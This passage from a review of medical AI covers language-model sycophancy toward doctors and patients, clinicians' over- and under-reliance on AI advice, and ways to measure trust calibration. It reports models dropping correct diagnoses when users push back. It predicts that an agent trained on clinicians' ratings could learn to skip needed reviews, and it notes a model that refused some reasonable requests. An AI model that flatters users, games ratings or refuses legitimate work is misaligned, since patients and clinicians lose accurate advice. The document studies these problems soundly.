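It is less certain that models agree more with doctors than with other users. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* tested five leading models with 200 invented cases and nine kinds of user. The models gave sycophantic answers 7.1% of the time overall, but more often to users in vulnerable roles than to those in positions of authority. The rate was highest for medical students, at 19.3%.

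Other researchers have simulated patients who press for a diagnosis or treatment. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested 20 models in emergency care scenarios and found that they gave in at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. They agreed to unnecessary scans (38.8%) more often than to opioids (25.0%).

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning new symptoms. Across nine models, the patient's diagnosis became the model's leading one in 23.2% of conversations. When the patient instead expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations on average. A doctor might therefore get a different answer just by sounding unconvinced, though the experiment did not include doctors.

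These percentages are not comparable across studies. Ping and colleagues counted only later challenges to answers that had been correct, whereas the 65.0% includes every change of leading diagnosis, some of which may have been improvements. But when the patient insisted on a diagnosis close to the right one, each model's accuracy on exam-style cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points.

### Whether newer models do better

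Comparing older and newer models on the same test is the fairest way to judge progress. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models four times after each answer. The models had to give a diagnosis for some questions and answer yes, no or maybe about a research finding for others. The table combines these results with those of Christophe and colleagues.

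| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its first diagnosis (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 38.6% | GPT-5: 83.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 91.9% | Gemini 3 Pro: 81.3% |
| Kept its first research answer (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 7.7% | GPT-5: 17.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35.4% | Gemini 3 Pro: 49.7% |
| Accuracy lost after an expert's wrong suggestion (Christophe and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 4.4 points | GPT-5.2: 11.2 points |

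The newer model did better in three of the five comparisons. The last one is doubtful, because Christophe and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 in their text as resistant to experts' suggestions, which contradicts their table. Kim and colleagues' figures are weak for a different reason, which is that a model gets credit for keeping any answer, even a wrong one. On the research questions, GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its correct answers but only 68% of its incorrect ones.

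Manoranjan and colleagues tested the newest models in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were the least likely of the nine models to adopt the patient's diagnosis. Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, and Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations, compared with 50.0% for the older Gemma-3-27B. But when the patient proposed a real disease close to the right one, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and Luna in 15.7%. When switches to any other diagnosis are included, the rates were 29.5% and 41.5%.

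Newer models seem better at rejecting absurd claims, but a doctor's wrong diagnosis is usually plausible. A hospital therefore can't assume that an upgrade will stop a model from agreeing with a mistaken doctor, and would have to test each new version by challenging its correct answers.

### Clinicians' feedback in the ADVOCATE programme

ADVOCATE, the US programme to develop AI agents for heart care, plans to train its agents on clinicians' feedback. In its call for proposals, ARPA-H says the clinical team should provide reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for both the agent that advises patients and the agent that supervises it. ARPA-H also names "AI sycophancy" as a risk and, to minimise it, requires developers to train the supervisory agent independently of the patient-facing one.

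That precaution seems to address the risk of the supervisor agreeing too readily with the agent it checks, but it would not stop either agent from learning to please the clinicians who rate it. A busy clinician may give the supervisory agent a poor rating for requesting a review that seemed unnecessary. If developers trained the agent on those ratings alone, it could learn to request fewer reviews and miss some that patients need. The clinicians' app must also reach a target acceptance score, which could add to the pressure to interrupt less.

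This is only a prediction. The call for proposals provides for clinical adjudicators and manual review as well as accuracy targets. Much will depend on whether clinicians rate how much they liked an interruption or use the patient's record to judge whether it was necessary.

### Ratings against written criteria

Human ratings can reward correctness if experts judge answers against written criteria. For the man with chest pain, a physician could write a list of criteria, known as a rubric, before seeing any answers:

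| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the pain may be angina | +10 |
| Recommends an urgent check of his heart | +8 |
| Explains the treatment of reflux clearly | +2 |
| Accepts reflux without mentioning the heart | −10 |

An answer that agreed with the doctor and explained the reflux drug well would score −8, while one that objected and recommended the check would score 18 out of 20. The doctor's opinion of the answer would not affect either score.

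HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics like this. Physicians wrote criteria for each of its conversations about health, and a language model checks answers against them. A preference rating records which answer someone would rather have, whereas a rubric lists particular facts, advice or mistakes to look for. The people who write a rubric can consult guidelines and colleagues before they settle on the criteria, and they haven't made a diagnosis that they might want to defend. Developers can also use rubric scores as a reward signal in training.

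Some evidence suggests that training models to put facts first works. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini, without ratings, on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals. It then rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that it had not seen in training, up from 12 before. But it carried out only 15 of 20 reasonable requests. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, but a doctor might not if the model refused one in four reasonable requests. A rubric can limit needless refusals and objections by deducting points for them.

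The people who write rubrics may also be wrong or fail to foresee a dangerous answer, and the grading model can make mistakes. A model could gain points by listing every possible diagnosis, which would be little help to a doctor with ten minutes per patient. Scores depend on the choice of questions as well. Ping and colleagues found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models, so a model could look safe because the test contained few of the questions that tend to produce sycophantic answers.

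A rubric that grades a single answer also can't show what happens when the doctor replies that she still thinks it is reflux. Manoranjan and colleagues recommend that tests of medical AI report how often a model keeps a correct diagnosis after such objections. Even if the model does, the doctor could still reject its advice, prescribe the reflux drug and send the man home.

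## How is trust calibration defined and measured?

A doctor under-relies on a chatbot by rejecting its correct warning about angina, and over-relies on it by accepting a wrong answer. One such case doesn't show whether the doctor's trust matches the tool's accuracy, because even a sensible user will sometimes reject good advice or follow bad advice. Researchers have to look at many cases and know how often the tool is right, which its users may not be able to tell them.

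### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three terms Lee and See use to describe how well a person's trust fits a machine. It is the match between the person's trust and what the machine can do.

Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an AI reads 95% of sharp X-rays correctly, 75% of average ones and 55% of blurred ones. If each kind is equally common, it is right 75% of the time overall. A radiologist who expects 75% accuracy on every kind of X-ray is perfectly calibrated on average, but her trust has no resolution. She will trust the AI too little on sharp images and too much on blurred ones.

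A colleague who expects 80%, 75% and 70% does slightly better, though his trust varies by only 10 points while the reader's capability varies by 40. Someone who expects 60%, 40% and 20% has good resolution, with expectations that span the full 40 points, but still underrates the reader by 35 points on every kind of image.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. Suppose an AI reader finds lung nodules well and rib fractures badly. A radiologist whose trust has high functional specificity will trust its nodule marks more than its fracture marks. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it will drop the night a faulty portable scanner starts sending poor images. With low temporal specificity, her trust would change only after the AI reader had performed badly for a long time.

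### Putting trust and capability on one scale

The radiologists in this example expressed their trust as a percentage, which makes it easy to compare with the reader's accuracy. Most trust questionnaires don't allow that comparison, because an average of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular error rate.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. The most common method was to have people use systems of different reliability and check whether they trusted the more reliable ones more. But people can notice a difference in reliability and still trust the worse system far more than it deserves. This may be true of people who give a trust score of 6 out of 7 to a system that is right 90% of the time and a score of 5 to one that is right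 60% of the time.

Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. A high correlation shows that trust rises and falls with reliability, but people could still be overreacting to each change.

Eighteen of the papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand some of them to an automated aid. The researchers calculated from the aid's reliability how many images participants should hand over. Handing over 18, for example, counted as too much trust, and handing over 10 as too little. This method gives a definite answer, but it infers an attitude from behaviour, and as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, people may delegate simply to save themselves work.

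Only two of the 96 papers were about medicine. Various other health studies did not qualify for the review because they aimed to increase trust regardless of the system's capabilities. Wischnewski and colleagues speculate that health studies focus on raising trust because users generally trust automated systems in health care too little. But if a tool was unreliable, raising trust in it would have made its users less safe.

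### Why people cannot report their own calibration

Researchers could ask clinicians directly whether their trust in a tool is about right. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea similar questions. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Three covered whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it.

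The more people trusted their system, the better calibrated they believed they were (a correlation of 0.63). This would be odd for a measure of real calibration, since extra trust worsens calibration in anyone who already trusts a system too much. Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed and states that the answers show only what people believe about their calibration. One explanation he offers is that people who trust a system feel confident in that trust even when it is excessive.

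Suppose two doctors each follow all of their AI tool's advice, and both strongly agree on a questionnaire that their trust matches the tool's performance. If one tool is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, the doctors' answers will be the same, but the doctor with the less accurate tool will make eight times as many mistakes.

People are only moderately good at reporting how much they rely on a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

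General attitudes to automation can be misleading too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those with low scores. A hospital that used such a questionnaire to choose staff for vigilance training might have picked the wrong people.

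### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

Researchers can avoid these problems by recording what people do with each piece of advice. Suppose an AI says whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and it is right in 80 of 100 cases. Dr Okafor and Dr Lind each read all 100 X-rays with its help and accept its advice 80 times. The table shows which advice each doctor accepts.

| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) |
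|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | Appropriate reliance: Okafor 78, Lind 64 | Over-reliance: Okafor 2, Lind 16 |
| Clinician rejects it | Under-reliance: Okafor 2, Lind 16 | Appropriate rejection: Okafor 18, Lind 4 |

To compare clinicians or tools, researchers turn the two kinds of error into rates:

Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

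Dr Okafor follows 2 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 10%, and rejects 2 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 2.5%. Dr Lind's over-reliance rate is 80% and under-reliance rate is 20%. Both doctors accept 80 of the 100 answers, so a hospital that logged only how often they accepted the advice would see no difference between them.

Dr Lind can't tell the tool's good advice from its bad. He accepts 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, as we would expect if he had picked 80 cases at random. Yet he would look well calibrated, because his overall acceptance rate matches the tool's 80% accuracy.

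When there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so the consequences for patients are easy to calculate. The number of cases a clinician gets right is the AI's 80 correct answers, minus the right advice the clinician rejected, plus the wrong advice the clinician rejected. Dr Okafor gets 80 − 2 + 18 = 96 cases right, and Dr Lind gets 80 − 16 + 4 = 68. If Dr Lind had accepted everything, he would have had the worst possible over-reliance rate, 100%, but would have got 80 cases right. An over-reliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without the under-reliance rate.

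As a tool gets better, it becomes harder for a clinician to improve on it. If the AI were right in 96 of 100 cases, a doctor who caught half of its errors would gain two correct answers. Rejecting three of the AI's 96 correct answers would more than cancel that gain.

Combining the two kinds of success into one figure can also hide the fact that people got no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people follow the AI somewhat more, which increased overall appropriate reliance because the AI was usually right.

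Over-reliance is also harder to measure precisely, because good tools are rarely wrong. Dr Okafor's rate of 10% is based on only 20 wrong answers, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%. If the tool were right 98% of the time, researchers would need about 1,000 cases to collect 20 wrong answers. They could use fewer cases with a simulated AI that errs as often as they choose, but people may behave differently with a tool that is wrong more often than the real one.

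### What the clinician thought before the advice

These rates don't measure whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Suppose two doctors each see 20 pieces of wrong advice and end up agreeing with 10, so both have an over-reliance rate of 50%. The first doctor had the right answer in all 20 cases before seeing the advice, then switched to the AI's wrong answer in 10. The second had already made the same mistake as the AI in 10 cases and kept his right answer in the other 10. The AI harmed the first doctor's patients but made no difference to the second's. The second doctor needs to get better at reading X-rays, and a warning about automation bias would not help him.

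In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate these cases. Both require the clinician to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the clinician switched from a wrong answer to the right one ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

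Relative self-reliance = cases where the clinician kept her right answer ÷ cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Higher scores are better on both measures. The doctor who gave up 10 of her 20 right answers kept the other 10, so her relative self-reliance is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Her colleague was right at first in 10 of the cases and kept all 10 answers, so his relative self-reliance is 100%. If he was wrong at first in 12 cases where the AI was right, and he corrected 9 of them, his relative AI reliance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%.

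Researchers need to report both measures, because one can improve while the other gets worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

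Schemmer and colleagues' measures also have drawbacks, because they leave out every case in which the clinician and the AI agreed at first, including those in which both were wrong. A tool that makes the same mistakes as its users could therefore score well while patients come to harm. For example, a doctor who missed the same 10 cases as the AI could still have perfect relative self-reliance, even though all 10 patients were misdiagnosed.

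Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may also change how they respond to it. Buçinca and colleagues used this as one of their forcing designs, which made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong picks. A radiologist who normally sees the AI's marks as soon as she opens a scan might therefore do better in such an experiment than at work.

### When the advice is a number

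Some tools estimate a quantity, so the clinician can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far she moves:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor judges from an X-ray of a child's hand that the bones look 10 years old. The AI estimates 12, and she settles on 11. She has moved one year out of a possible two, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the AI's.

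No single value is ideal. If she and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, she should usually move halfway towards the AI's estimate. If the AI is much more accurate, she should move most of the way. The formula ignores direction, because the vertical bars remove minus signs. If she had changed her estimate from 10 to 9, the result would still be 0.5, even though she moved away from the advice. The formula doesn't include the true age, so researchers have to compare both of her estimates with it to find out whether she was right to move.

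### A shortage of agreed measures

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure whether people rely on AI when they should. From 729 search results, it identified 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured this through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, the measure that could not distinguish Dr Okafor from Dr Lind.

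The review groups the studies under three approaches. Ten studies took what it calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used Cabitza and colleagues' approach, which classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or detrimental. The table lists the terms used in each approach for the eight possible sequences of events.

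| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
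| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

If a doctor corrects her own mistake on the AI's advice, that is appropriate reliance in the traditional scheme but beneficial over-reliance in Cabitza and colleagues' scheme.

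Formulas with the same name can differ too. The over-reliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only the cases in which people changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the advice, and divides them by all the cases in which they first disagreed with the AI. For the doctor who had already made the AI's 10 mistakes himself, this formula gives 0%. Dividing the number of times he followed wrong advice by the number of times he received it gives 50%. Over-reliance rates from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both papers calculated them the same way.

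Few of the reviewed studies involved professionals doing their own jobs. Twenty of the 22 tested laypeople or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Few tracked how people's reliance changes as they get to know a system. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not yet agreed on common measures, and that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

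### The case against measuring reliance, and for it

Sivaraman and colleagues think that even an agreed measure of reliance would miss much of what makes a clinical tool useful. Reliance measures assume that the clinician and the AI do the same task, and that the clinician either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. In clinical work, their tasks often differ. A model might predict a patient's risk of dying within a year, while the doctor has to decide what to do about it.

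Clinicians may also use the AI differently at work than they did in the experiment. Researchers usually show clinicians a case and then the AI's prediction, so the clinicians consider it. On a ward, the same prediction could appear after the doctor has entered her order, too late to be useful. A doctor might also disagree with a risk score but use its explanation to discuss the risks with her patient. In an experiment, researchers would count this as a rejection, even though the tool helped her.

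Sivaraman and colleagues want more realistic studies. Radiologists, for example, could write their diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of clicking to accept or reject the AI's. Researchers could also measure how well clinicians achieve their wider goals. Researchers should not expect results for a tool in one role, such as an alert, to hold for a tool in another, such as a reference manual.

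These are good reasons not to judge a tool on reliance alone, but Sivaraman and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon measures of trust and reliance. The measures are most useful where someone can establish the correct answer, for example with a biopsy or a later scan. If an AI image reader misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, that patient gains nothing from explanations that helped other patients understand their scans. A hospital needs to know how often this happens, and it can find out only by counting the cases in which clinicians followed wrong advice.

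Researchers can answer some of the objections by counting more carefully. If clinicians follow only part of a recommendation, researchers can judge each part separately. When Dr Rao ordered the whole sepsis package for a man with heart failure, the blood tests were reasonable but the fluid harmed him. Researchers can also record the consequences of wrong advice, so that an unnecessary blood test doesn't count as much as a missed cancer.

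The rates make less sense when there is no single correct answer. Two psychiatrists may reasonably choose different antidepressants for the same patient, so a doctor who rejects the AI's choice has not necessarily under-relied on it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed reliance measures mostly for tasks with fixed answers, and that text from generative AI often can't be checked against one. A chatbot's reply might contain a correct diagnosis, a wrong dose and a debatable suggestion about follow-up. Researchers could calculate over-reliance for the dose, but would need expert judgement or the patient's outcome to assess reliance on the suggestion.

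Researchers also have to decide whether a missing alert counts as advice. Counting only responses to alerts leaves out what Karraz and Shahin call AI omission trust, the tendency to find a missing alert reassuring. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients on a ward, the sepsis alert fired wrongly for 98 patients and failed to fire for four who had sepsis. Suppose a doctor gives unnecessary treatment to 10 of the 98 and overlooks sepsis in all four patients the tool missed. Her over-reliance rate is 10% if researchers count only alerts, and 14% (14 of 102) if they also treat each missing alert as advice that the patient does not have sepsis. The combined figure still looks fairly low, although she followed the tool's wrong advice for every patient whose sepsis it missed. Researchers would need to report false alarms and missed cases separately to show this.

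## What do clinicians do when the AI is wrong, and when it is right?

Clinicians generally do worse when an AI gives them wrong advice, and they also reject a fair amount of correct advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals made decisions with a real or simulated AI tool. Wrong advice lowered performance in 9 of 10 studies. In 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitudes, such as trust in AI, influenced how often they accepted the tool's recommendations.

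Researchers often compare how clinicians do with right and wrong AI advice, and clinicians would be expected to do better when the advice is right. A hospital also needs to know how its clinicians would have done without AI. None of the 11 studies measured how clinicians' attitudes toward AI affect their performance. Clinicians who think well of AI seem to accept more of its advice, but these studies can't show whether they accept more of the right advice in particular or more advice whether it is right or wrong.

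Only five of the 45 studies measured performance, decisions and attitudes together. If doctors are no more accurate after they get a good tool, they may have ignored it, or its wrong advice may have cancelled out the gains from its right advice. A researcher who recorded only their accuracy could not tell which, and a hospital that wrongly assumed they had ignored the tool might try to raise trust that was already too high.

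### Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

In *Do as AI say*, an influential early experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays with a short clinical history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI in half of the conditions and from an experienced radiologist in the other half.

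The quality of the advice had a large effect on accuracy, but the label had no detectable effect. The table shows how participants did on the two X-rays with wrong advice.

| Diagnoses with wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |
| One right, one wrong | 44% | 41% |
| Both right | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists therefore got about half of these cases right, and the other physicians about 38%. They would probably have made some of the mistakes without the advice. Physicians were much more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice on X-rays with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where it is often missed.

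Gaube and colleagues call participants who got both cases wrong "susceptible" and conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible. Two cases per person are too few to establish that. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would fail both times and 25% would succeed both times by chance alone, which is close to what happened.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

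| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are steep falls, though matching the exact category is a strict test. Confusing category 1 (nothing to report) with category 2 (a harmless finding) counts as an error but would rarely affect the patient. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow ratings that were too high, which can send healthy women for unnecessary tests.

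Every mammogram in that experiment came with a suggestion, so it could not show how the radiologists would have done alone. A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested readers both with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS, Britain's public health service, first interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they interpreted the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and cameras tracked their eyes during both readings.

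Lunit missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader had found 71% of these cancers (about 10) unaided, but found only 39% (five or six) with Lunit. Readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47). These results support Karraz and Shahin's hypothesis that clinicians find the absence of an alert reassuring.

Wrong marks had the opposite effect. In another 14 cases, Lunit marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these women without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such image, on which Lunit's marks had scores of 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area without AI but only two did with it, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

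The order of the readings could also explain these results, because readers always used the AI in the second one. If they had become less inclined to call women back by then, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whatever Lunit displayed. A study in which half of the readers used the AI first could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

Radiologists in a study from Milan were less easily misled. They followed deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

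### Wrong advice in words

Language models can justify a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how 44 physicians in Pakistan responded to correct and incorrect AI recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written case descriptions (vignettes), and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

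Three reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

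NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the errors may have been larger. The trial shows that even trained physicians who choose when to look at the advice do worse when it is wrong than when it is right. Because both groups had ChatGPT, the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

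Doctors can also recognise what an image shows and still follow wrong advice about what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents training in breast imaging, scored their choice of BI-RADS category and their plan for the patient separately. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents who had chosen the right category still changed their plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. They chose a wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations, so scoring the categories alone would have missed most of the harm.

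Nurses use decision support too, but few of these experiments include them. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses's *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), 59 of the 68 participants were nurses and the other nine were physicians. Each participant read 21 vignettes with an AI recommendation, which was right in 10 and deliberately wrong in 11. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

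Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

Participants failed to record 50 decisions, mostly because one version of the task had a 45-second limit. The researchers counted these as rejections, which affected the figures slightly. Without them, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones. The study was a small pilot that recruited participants through a paid survey company, and nobody independently checked their qualifications.

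### Right advice that clinicians reject

Experiments designed to study over-reliance often contain evidence of under-reliance too. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists still gave the wrong rating to about 18% to 20% of the images for which the AI suggested the right one.

Doctors use a camera to look for early signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to the disease. In a study of this task, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's suggestion, and then decided again. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and their final diagnosis was wrong.

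In the published figures, examiners' final decisions were right about 74% of the time and the AI's suggestions more than 80% of the time. Examiners would therefore have made fewer mistakes by accepting every suggestion. Right suggestions did lead examiners to correct their own mistakes in about 8% of decisions.

Dermatologists may be even more reluctant to rely on AI. Choudhury and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Küper and colleagues tested 223 dermatologists on skin images. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement. Whether that caution would help patients depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the dermatologist.

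Some evidence is less direct, because researchers found that clinicians gained little from a strong tool but did not record what the clinicians did with its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked through diagnostic cases. All had their usual reference sources, and half of the physicians also had access to GPT-4. That access did not significantly improve their reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

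This result could have occurred because physicians rejected a better answer from the chatbot or because they never got one. Someone who asks a chatbot one narrow question about a drug or a symptom will not see the diagnosis it would have produced from the whole case. Training in how to prompt the chatbot would help physicians who never got the better answer, but if they saw it and rejected it, the problem is trust.

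Later trials have been somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks where information arrived in stages. It also cites work suggesting that physicians trained in AI benefit more. Its own experiment used spoken cases instead of written ones, and the AI made suggestions while a physician was still questioning a simulated patient. It too found a sign of over-reliance.

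The effect of AI on accuracy also varies a great deal between radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 conditions, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer on a 100-point scale. With AI, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the change could noticeably move a radiologist up or down among colleagues. Across all the radiologists, AI had almost no average benefit because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

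Two other studies of image reading found no clear gain from AI. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists' three best guesses included the right diagnosis for 75.4% of scans without AI and 78.3% with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) pooled studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography and found no significant improvement when radiologists used AI.

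Most published studies are more positive. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and classed the results of 121 (86%) as favourable. They warn against reading this as an estimate of how well AI works, because a favourable result could be about speed or user acceptance, and many of the studies took place in controlled settings.

Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. This seems to contradict the earlier review, but they could both be right. If physicians alone are right in 70% of cases, the AI in 85% and physicians with AI in 78%, the physicians have gained 8 percentage points by using the AI but would have gained 15 by always following it.

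### Whether experience helps

In their review, Jackson and colleagues found mixed support for the idea that experts resist wrong advice better and novices gain more from right advice. AI helped experts and non-experts to a similar degree in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. (These add up to 17, although the review gives the total as 16.) Experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did in five of the ten studies that compared their decisions, and the other five showed no clear relationship.

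Jackson and colleagues suggest that expertise mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice, and that the benefit then depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, a consultant in 90% and a trainee in 60%. If both clinicians accept every suggestion, both will be right 80% of the time, so the trainee gains 20 percentage points and the consultant loses 10. The consultant therefore has good reason to be harder to persuade. But a consultant who is just as hard to persuade when an AI is right 95% of the time will miss much of its benefit.

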